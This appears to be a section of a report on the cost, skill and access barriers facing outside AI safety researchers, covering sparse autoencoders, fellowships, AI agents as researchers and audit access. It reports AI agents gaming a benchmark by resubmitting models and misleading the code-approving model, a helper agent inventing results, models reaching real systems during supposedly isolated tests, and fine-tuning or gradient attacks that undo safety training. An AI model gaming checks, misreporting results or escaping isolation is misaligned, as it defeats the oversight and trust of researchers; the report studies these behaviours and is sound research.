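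Shi and colleagues' main experiments took about 435 hours on consumer-grade RTX 4090D cards and cost roughly $650. Training the SAE and extracting its features took only 15 of those hours. The reward models took 150 hours for their method and 270 for the comparison methods. A group with a tenth of the budget could have trained the SAE but could not have run most of the comparisons that make the result believable. Even at this price, Shi and colleagues say they used only small models because of computational constraints.

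Studying a larger model requires more memory, even if the experiments are short. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Earlier that year, Betley and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Giordani asked whether such a model learns something new or loses what earlier training taught it.

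Giordani compared three versions of the model: the base model, the same model after training to be a helpful and safe assistant, and the assistant after further training on insecure code. In the early layers, the third version's activations resembled the assistant's. In deeper layers, they drifted back towards the base model's. He also examined how assistant training had shifted the activations. One of the main directions of the shift for insecure code was very similar to the main direction for toxic answers. If the model uses the same internal mechanism to avoid both, damaging that mechanism in one area would affect the other too.

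Giordani concludes that insecure code erodes earlier safety training, but some of his evidence is not specific to safety. The base and misaligned versions both gave harmful answers a higher probability than the assistant version did, but they also gave a higher probability to harmless code and correct answers to trivia questions. The misaligned model may have lost part of its assistant training in general, not just its safety training.

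The experiments used one to three A100s, data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so one chip can hold one version at a time. According to Giordani, a single A100 is enough for all the experiments if the researcher loads the versions in turn, although one step may run out of memory on fewer than three. He doesn't give the total hours used, but even a full week on three chips would cost about $760.

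Many university groups can also fine-tune small models for safety. To test their idea, Lee, Park and colleagues gave a model harmful prompts with an instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They kept the safe responses and trained the model to give them without the instruction. This departs slightly from the ideal in their proof because the instruction changes how the model responds, but without it the model would produce few refusals to learn from.

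*THINKSAFE* tested its method on models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, using two H100 chips. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the average rate of harmful answers and needless refusals fell from 48.2% to 29.7%, while the average reasoning score fell from 45.0 to 44.0. The paper also reports better safety in about a seventh of the time taken by a popular reinforcement-learning method, in which the model keeps generating new answers throughout training. The time saved matters more to a group with two chips than to a company with thousands.

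### Interpretability tools at scale

Training a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be cheap, even for a real language model. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, it took about 24 hours on an A100 and cost $36. But following a calculation through the whole model is expensive because it requires many SAEs, each covering only one position in one layer.

Lieberum and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built SAEs for every layer of two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B version. The two smaller models account for most of the total:

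> (26 + 42 layers) × 3 positions per layer × 2 sizes of SAE = 408 SAEs

They also trained each SAE at several settings of λ, so the release contains more than 2,000.

The paper gives enough detail to estimate the price of training one SAE. For an SAE with 131,000 features, each training step processed 4,096 sets of activations and took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Training on 8 billion sets therefore took about 2 million steps and 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours ($290). At that rate, all 2,000 SAEs would have taken 390,000 chip-hours, or nearly $600,000. This is a rough estimate, accurate only to the order of magnitude, because many of the SAEs were smaller and a few were much larger. Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute at over 20% of that used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

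Storage was another obstacle. The 8 billion sets of activations from a single position in the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, enough to fill more than 22,000 one-terabyte drives. Researchers can avoid storing activations by generating them as needed, but then they must rerun the language model every time they change a setting. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating it once. A group that wants only one SAE and knows its settings in advance does not need to store the activations.

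Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first release.

| Work | Source | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toy model | *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.5 | under $1 |
| One SAE for a language model | *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | 24 | $36 |
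| One large SAE | *Gemma Scope* | about 195 | $290 |
| Training and comparing small reward models | *SAFER* | 435 | $650 |
| More than 2,000 SAEs | *Gemma Scope* | up to a few hundred thousand | up to about $600,000 |

The first four rows total less than $1,000, about a fortieth of what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost. Most outside groups cannot afford the last row, and Lieberum and colleagues say that the cost of training a full set limits research outside industry. Training a new frontier model is even less affordable. The compute for Gemini Ultra cost over 300 times the table's estimate for Gemma Scope, which rules out any experiment that has to change how such a model learns from the start.

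Using SAEs that someone else has trained costs much less than training new ones. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used Gemma Scope to study planning in the 2B model and took 250 hours on A40 chips, or about $375. Nearly all of that went on altering groups of features to see how the output changed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which checked several released collections, needed at most 150,000 sets of activations to evaluate an SAE, while training each one in Gemma Scope took at least 4 billion.

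An expensive method is not always the most useful one. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Outside researchers who could not afford to build a collection like Gemma Scope 2 may therefore have missed less than its cost suggests.

These figures are probably too low, because compute statements often leave out failed and exploratory runs. They also exclude wages. Employing a doctoral student for six months on a study like *SAFER* costs far more than $650, which suggests that skilled people could be harder to afford than compute.

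### What researchers say holds them back

In mid-2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about this. The survey, *Compute Survey 2022*, led to a report in 2023 and to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a paper at AAAI, a major AI conference.

For its survey, CSET collected contact details for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If everyone on the lists got an invitation, fewer than 2% responded. About two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

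| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

The 90% figure is weak evidence about what limits researchers, since almost anyone would call skill important, even people with plenty of it. The budget question is more informative because it made respondents choose. CSET also asked how often respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned projects over the previous two years, and why. They had rejected and abandoned projects significantly more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

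Still, 76% of them had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Many language researchers in the 2021 survey by Lee, Puerto and colleagues had also had to give up an experiment for lack of compute. Together, the two surveys suggest that a shortage of compute often makes a project smaller or worse but seldom prevents it.

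Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project (the difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.20), although academics reported spending less money. Academics may have reported lower spending partly because 82% of them used their institution's own machines, compared with 52% of industry researchers, and some probably counted these machines as free.

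But GPU-hours do not measure how powerful the GPUs are. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have had cheaper and slower GPUs. Given the fivefold difference in hardware at NeurIPS, groups with equal GPU-hours could have had very different amounts of computing power. Academics were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access (p = 0.004).

The survey is also limited as evidence about safety research today because it took place before ChatGPT came out and before agent tests became common. A question about GPU-hours would miss most of the cost of studies such as *ORBIT*, whose main expense is fees for using providers' models.

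The survey also covered AI research in general. Only 143 respondents worked on language, slightly fewer than the 151 in computer vision, and others worked on robotics or reinforcement learning. Musser, the CSET report's lead author, argued in The Hill that policy should respond to the whole field and "not just to a few important but anomalous language models". That is reasonable for national AI policy, but most safety researchers study those few models.

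Respondents who used the most compute worried most about not having enough, and academics among them worried more than any other group. Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute constrains a small minority of AI researchers. Safety researchers who work with large language models probably belong to that minority. Outsiders cannot check this in the survey data because CSET could not release individual answers under research-ethics rules.

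People also choose projects that fit their means. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. The survey may therefore understate how much compute shapes research, because people who never consider expensive projects have none to reject. But the comment also supports the opposing view, that researchers with little compute have plenty of worthwhile things to study.

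CSET warns that providing compute on a large scale could worsen inequality, because heavy users have the most reason to ask for more and already know how to use it.

The survey is evidence against the broad claim that compute is the main obstacle for most AI researchers. It provides much less evidence about safety research on large models. There, whether compute is the main obstacle depends on how much researchers can learn from cheaper studies of small models.

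### When findings on small models carry over

Emergent misalignment has been found in both an affordable model and a leading commercial one. Giordani reports that Betley and colleagues saw the effect most strongly in GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models when it came out in 2024, and in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that he later studied. Someone with a single A100 can therefore examine the internal workings of a failure that also occurs in a closed model.

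The same behaviour may have different causes in different models, though. Giordani's explanation is based on Qwen's activations, and outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4o's to check whether it applies there. The effect was also weaker in the other models that Betley and colleagues tested, so finding it in two very different models doesn't mean every model will show it to the same degree.

Safety training provides an example of a result that changes with size. Researchers have found that teaching a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at reasoning, a loss some call the "safety tax". Lee, Park and colleagues tested several existing training methods on Qwen3 models. The table gives the change in the average score on four reasoning tests, in percentage points, calculated from their results:

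| Training method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | −4.3 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| SafeChain | −5.1 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| STAR-1 | −3.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

STAR-1 trains a model on 1,000 selected examples from a larger model. A group that could afford only the smallest model would conclude that this training clearly reduces performance, but on the two larger models tested, average performance does not drop. With SafeChain, the drop is still large at 1.7 billion parameters and nearly gone at 4 billion.

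Averages can hide differences between tasks. With STAR-1, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 5 points lower on a difficult mathematics competition and 6 points higher on school-level problems, so the safety tax may have moved to harder tasks instead of vanishing. The table shows that a conclusion from one small model can fail on a model only three times as large. It cannot show what would happen at the frontier, because all three models are tiny compared with frontier models.

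Testing models of several small sizes is an inexpensive safeguard. If an effect stays the same or changes steadily as models grow, researchers have some basis for guessing how larger ones will behave. With only three sizes, the guess is still risky, because the results for STAR-1 changed abruptly between the first and second sizes but hardly at all between the second and third.

Whether a finding from small models holds for large ones also depends on what causes it. The proof in *THINKSAFE* applies to models of any size because it does not involve the number of parameters. A failure caused by a training method used on both small and large models has a fair chance of appearing in both. But a failure that requires an advanced ability cannot appear in a model that lacks that ability. For instance, an agent that cannot plan a long deception will pass a test for deception, even if a more capable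 version would fail it.

Google DeepMind says one reason it extended its tools to models with 27 billion parameters is that some behaviours appear only at scale. Its example is a model of that size that helped find a possible new route for treating cancer. The example supports the general point, but it does not show which dangers researchers would miss by studying a smaller model, because it involves a useful ability rather than a safety failure, and the company did not train its tools on that model.

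Finding a failure in a small model is more useful than finding none. A failure gives researchers something specific to look for in larger models, often with a short and inexpensive test. A small model may behave well only because it isn't capable of the bad behaviour.

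## Which skills safety research needs and who has them

AI researchers in CSET's survey most wanted to spend extra money on "talent", which covers several skills that few people combine. Even one stress test requires at least seven skills, from framing the question to knowing the test's subject matter.

### What one stress test takes

To test whether an AI agent lies to its user, someone first has to turn this worry into a claim that an experiment could prove wrong. This is hard because an agent that reports something false may simply be mistaken. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, define deception as stating something under pressure that the model privately knows to be false. Testing for it requires measuring both what the model treats as true in a neutral setting and what it asserts under pressure. Chen and colleagues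 count lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, since a fix for one may not work for the other.

The group also needs suitable test questions. Before accepting an existing benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were right and that the model was showing the behaviour rather than misunderstanding the question.

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it. An agent that fails because of a bad set-up can look less capable than it is, and a less experienced team might blame the model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem repeatedly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* One model, GPT-5.3 Codex, could not use their scaffold effectively. Claude Opus 4.8 with its reasoning turned off skimmed the literature and produced papers too poor to send to reviewers. With reasoning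 on, a bug in the scaffold kept crashing the session, so the team had to add an automatic reset, which fired 19 times in two runs. Each time, the agent lost part of its working memory.

Then someone has to run the test many times. If each run takes an hour, doing the 3,000 runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 one after another would take four months, so engineers do many at once. They write software that restarts crashed runs, keeps the settings identical and saves a full record of each run.

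The group also has to isolate every run by controlling what the agent can reach. This has become a separate skill because agents can run code and use networks, so a set-up mistake can harm people outside the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during tests that should have been isolated. Both companies employ security specialists, which few university groups do.

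Isolation also keeps the answers away from the agent. Chen and colleagues stored their hidden test data under a separate user account that only the scoring program could read, and the program returned only overall scores.

Scores alone do not explain why an agent behaved as it did, so someone has to read the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' raw model calls and code. They found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five. They also found that one agent had saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository. The team did not fully agree on how to interpret what they read. Some saw a lack of creativity, while others saw a tendency to settle on one idea too early.

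Statistics decides how much the results can support. To make sure that safety training had not damaged a model in other ways, Chen and colleagues tested each one on 200 prompts that check whether it follows instructions. They rejected a model only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. If a model passes a share q of n prompts, that interval is roughly

> q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

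With q = 0.7 and n = 200, each interval extends 6.4 percentage points either way, so the two stop overlapping only after a drop of about 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten training methods that Chen and colleagues reported, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed the check. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. Using it to detect a drop of about 6.5 points would take four times as many prompts. A statistician would probably have compared the two models prompt by prompt instead, which often detects smaller changes with the same number of prompts.

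Some tests also need knowledge from outside AI. A grader who knows no biology cannot tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous or just sounds convincing but is wrong. In computer security, researchers in a fellowship run by Anthropic built agents that found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and confirming that such a finding is real takes a security specialist.

One training programme's selection formula gives an idea of how much each skill counts. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a research fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the formula MATS used to score applicants for experimental research in summer 2026. Research skills made up 50% of the score, machine-learning engineering 17.5%, soft skills 15%, software engineering 10.5% and mathematics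 7%.

These weights are a compromise between mentors who want different skills. In an unsigned analysis of its own selection, MATS (2026) found that interpretability groups favoured mathematics and research skills, while groups working on control and oversight (keeping a possibly untrustworthy model in check) favoured software engineering and soft skills.

### Why the skills concentrate

Much of this knowledge is never published. Papers describe the scaffold that worked but seldom the ones that failed, so beginners learn a good deal by working with someone who has already made those mistakes. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that 38% of participants considered mentoring the most valuable part, and that publication record and funding were the biggest obstacles participants faced afterwards.

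Contacts also help people get into MATS, where a reference from an AI safety organisation had a stronger link with selection than any other type of reference. This may be partly because such organisations hire able people, but it still puts good applicants who have never met anyone in the field at a disadvantage.

Pay varies widely even among people at the start of their careers. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. The winter 2027 fellows at MATS will receive $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals. Pay is higher for experienced people. Chen and colleagues paid the safety researchers in their study $150 an hour, which would be $6,000 for a 40-hour week.

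In CSET's 2022 survey, most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry. A university that wants to keep its researchers may therefore need to offer more than compute.

The mentors and offices are mostly in or near London and San Francisco. Anthropic's fellows can work in London or in Berkeley, near San Francisco, and MATS has its main offices in the same two places. OpenAI gives its fellows desks at Constellation, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In London, many groups share one building, the London Initiative for Safe AI. ARENA, a training course held there, lists Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and at least five other programmes that train or support researchers among the tenants.

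People who share a building can easily ask each other why an experiment keeps crashing, but someone in Nairobi has to move to get the same help. Distance is not an absolute barrier, because MATS pays for travel and helps with visas, and OpenAI's programme allows remote work.

### Training programmes and fellowships

The fellowships pay people to do a research project under a mentor. The table shows what three of them offer, with a dash where the announcements give no figure.

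| | MATS, summer 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months | just under 5 months |
| Applicants | 2,203 | – | – |
| Places | 126 offers | over 200 fellows since early 2025 | – |
| Stipend | $15,000, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | monthly, amount not given |
| Compute | $12,000 | about $15,000 a month | credits for OpenAI's models |
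| Later careers | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | still under way |

An Anthropic fellow's compute budget is about $60,000 over four months, one and a half times the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. That is enough for most of the safety tests with published prices. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, which the fellows then choose and shape with them. Most fellows use public models and tools rather than the company's internal ones.

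More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship. Anthropic had earlier announced that over 80% produced papers. The share may be lower now because not every paper produced is published and recent fellows have had less time, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the programme got worse.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, it is open to people from fields such as computer science, social science and cybersecurity, and does not require particular academic credentials. Each fellow must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

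ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in machine-learning engineering for safety work rather than a research fellowship. It had 29 participants in London in January and February 2026, and 26 in May and June. The two groups rated their enjoyment at 9.7 and 8.8 out of 10, which is weak evidence of what they learned.

Courses like this are fairly cheap for a funder. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £817,200 for ARENA (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025). If that paid for three courses of 28 people, the cost would be just under £10,000 per person.

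### Do they spread skills or select people who have them?

MATS turns away most of the people who apply. Of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, 804 got as far as applying to individual mentors, and 5.7% received an offer. Demand has grown quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications five cohorts ago, 878 in the next cohort and 2,210 in the latest. Not all of these people are new to the field, since 569 of the latest applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

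The scoring formula favours people who have done similar work. It multiplies an applicant's research score by 1.0 if their experience matches the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one. An outstanding biologist who applied for an interpretability project could lose 20 points out of 100.

The programme also selects for how applicants think about AI. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a question in which applicants rank the risks from AI and are scored against a reference ordering. Mentors listed 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth on this question, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The number of earlier safety programmes an applicant had attended made almost no difference.

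MATS is not very good at predicting who will do well, so selection may explain less than the evidence so far suggests. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Each cohort had fewer than 70 people, and statistical models fitted to so few people tend to look more accurate than they are. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards.

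One reading is that much of what makes a good safety researcher develops during the fellowship. Another is that everyone admitted had done well on the test, so their scores varied too little for any link to show up. Mentors' ratings are also a rough measure, because a mentor who likes a fellow tends to rate everything about them highly. The data are not enough to tell which of these matters most.

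MATS surveyed 123 former fellows in 2025 and asked how the programme had helped them. Greater skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV got 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Credentials and contacts together therefore came up more than twice as often as skill. The fellows who chose to respond were probably more successful than those who didn't.

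Some people have entered safety research programs without the usual background. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant accepted for autumn 2026 reports having had no machine-learning experience and little work experience. Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and other fields, and it requires neither a PhD nor published papers. These examples don't show how often such applicants are accepted.

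Career figures also don't show whether these programmes teach skills or mainly select people who already have them. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports 90%. MATS also says that around 10% of its alumni have helped to found organisations, including Apollo Research. A programme that accepts one applicant in eighteen would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. A fairer test would compare the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 with the 63 whom mentors liked enough to put on the waiting list. If both groups have similar careers a few years from now, the programme mainly selected people who were already able.

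On this evidence, the fellowships seem to do more to find able people and give them a mentor, money and a reputation than to teach beginners. That is still useful, because a talented engineer without a mentor may never do any safety research. ARENA comes closer to spreading skills, but its first stated aim is to find high-quality participants, and about 55 people in half a year is few compared with MATS's 2,203 applicants.

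Some of the trained people also stop being outside researchers. If the 35% figure applied to all 200 of Anthropic's fellows, about 70 of them would now work for the company.

### AI agents as researchers

Training people takes years, so it would help if AI agents could supply the missing skills. Two studies of this from the summer of 2026 got very different results, although both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8.

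Chen and colleagues assigned AI agents to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After another model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned before trying again.

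For each benchmark, the score was the part of the distance to a perfect result that the new method covered:

> share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.60 to 0.70 would have closed 25% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the values together, an agent that failed to improve the model on even one benchmark ended up with a mean of zero.

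The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. The best method for each also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In follow-up experiments on sycophancy, however, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure. Picking the best of so many noisy results also overstates how good the best method is. If 150 methods were all equally good, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above the average by chance. For these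 reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

Another test compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. This suggests that research taste matters little when a benchmark already defines success.

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens without such a benchmark. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra money for GPUs to find an answer and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS.

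The agents did all the engineering, apart from one bug in the scaffold that the researchers had to fix. They set up GPUs, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed before the experiment had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The papers were still poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one received a 2 and the other a 1, and both reviewers confidently rejected them. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures.

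Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the texts, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

The two results are easier to reconcile once we compare what the agents had to decide. Chen and colleagues had made the difficult judgements about which failures to study, which benchmarks measured them properly and what would count as cheating before their agents started. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

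Both sets of agents also tended to settle on one approach. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used one family of techniques. This did little harm when the agents could measure their progress with a score, but in an open-ended project it left them improving an idea that was not worth pursuing.

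### Less engineering, more tokens

Agents can therefore do a good part of the engineering at a price many groups could pay. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training and scoring 150 models would take up to about 150 GPU-hours, or $225 at $1.50 an hour, though the chips they used probably cost more. The total is around $1,200 per failure, about what one of their human researchers would earn in an eight-hour day.

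Open-ended work costs more and is harder to budget for. The two main agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study spent about $1,000 and $1,200 of their $3,000 on model fees, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use it all. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent the full amount in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper.

Someone still has to check the work, and that is expensive. Expert reviewers needed days to grade the papers in depth. At $150 an hour, two days of an expert's time would cost $2,400, about twice the token cost of either main agent.

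Agents also create new work for people who can read transcripts. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed, 39 involved cheating. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of the test or tried to mislead the model that approved their code. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to find the cheating because the transcripts were too long to read in full. A small group that copies this approach still has to be able to tell whether its monitor works.

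Compute budgets at MATS have already moved in this direction. MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows less for compute than for living costs. MATS reversed that for the autumn, and MATS has gone further for the winter:

| MATS cohort | Stipend per month | Compute per month |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical tracks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 |

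The winter figure is a maximum, and the general budget MATS advertises for the same cohort is half that, $24,000 over three months. Agents probably don't explain the whole increase, since the newest models also cost more to run. Still, even the summer budget of $4,000 a month would have paid for three searches like Chen and colleagues'.

Using AI agents for engineering work helps a small group with a clear question and a good benchmark, because a few thousand dollars in tokens is easier to find than an experienced engineer. But it also turns part of the skills gap into a funding gap, and the laboratories' largest advantage is money. A laboratory can run a thousand agents as easily as a small group runs five, and it employs many of the people who know how to check the agents' work.

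It can also use them on models that nobody else has. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The audit covered only the ten failures, so this does not mean that an agent can replace the company's whole process. But an outside group could not have attempted the experiment without Anthropic's permission, however many tokens it could afford.

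## Access to models that money alone does not buy

A well-funded, skilled group may still be unable to run a stress test because the company that owns the model won't allow it. For example, the group may want to test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The version on sale refuses many such requests, and trying to bypass the refusals may break the terms of service. The company may have a version that doesn't refuse, but outsiders need its permission to use it.

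### What each level of access can establish

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a model through its public interface and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, which gives access to the model's inner workings. Black-box tests can prove that a failure occurs in the product people use. A test that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the dangerous ability, it may have refused to use it, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests may keep researchers from collecting enough runs.

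Researchers can separate these explanations if the company lifts the safeguards, either by switching off the filters or by providing a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The results show roughly what a malicious user could do after getting past the safeguards, and comparing results with the filters on and off shows how much protection the filters add. Some evaluators also see the model's raw reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal or deliberately poor performance from a lack of ability.

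Fine-tuning can show whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. If an ability returns that easily, the model probably never lost it. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning for some closed models, including GPT-4o, which let outside researchers discover emergent misalignment in that model.

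A company can also reveal the probability that its model gives to each possible next token. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

> P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A researcher can therefore calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without sampling until it appears. For a reply with a chance of 1 in 10,000, one pass through the model replaces about 30,000 samples. This works best for short answers, because a long harmful reply can take too many forms for anyone to add up all their probabilities.

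Researchers with access to a model's weights and activations can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Gradients make it much more efficient to search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. Researchers can also alter the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text, and apply interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

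Researchers with complete access to a model's weights still don't know how the company trained it. Training data and records can show whether the model was trained on the test questions, in which case a high score means little, or whether it was accidentally rewarded for bad behaviour. Logs of past incidents show what the model has already done inside the company. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information outside-the-box access. It also saves work, since finding good settings for a fine-tuning experiment can take weeks or months, and the developer has usually found them already.

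With early access, evaluators' findings can influence the decision to release a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if evaluators start earlier, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they tested.

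### Whether queries are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction, and they have to guess which ones matter. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can rule one out. Backdoors, for example, are especially easy to miss because they make a model misbehave only when the input contains a hidden trigger. A company that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

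Their example is sycophancy. An auditor with black-box access can check whether a model panders to conservative and liberal users by reading many of its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to them.

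This inference depends on the classifier, which may fail because it is too simple. A successful classifier wouldn't prove sycophancy either, since a model can represent someone's politics without pandering to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem. Their argument is therefore more convincing about the limits of queries than about what white-box methods can already prove. The case for white-box attacks is stronger, because they find failures that researchers would be very unlikely to find by guessing.

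Some of these attacks also work without access to the closed model. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. But if an attack fails to transfer, researchers don't know whether a better one would succeed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access shows how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access where an audit calls for more scrutiny. Whether companies can grant deeper access safely is a harder question.

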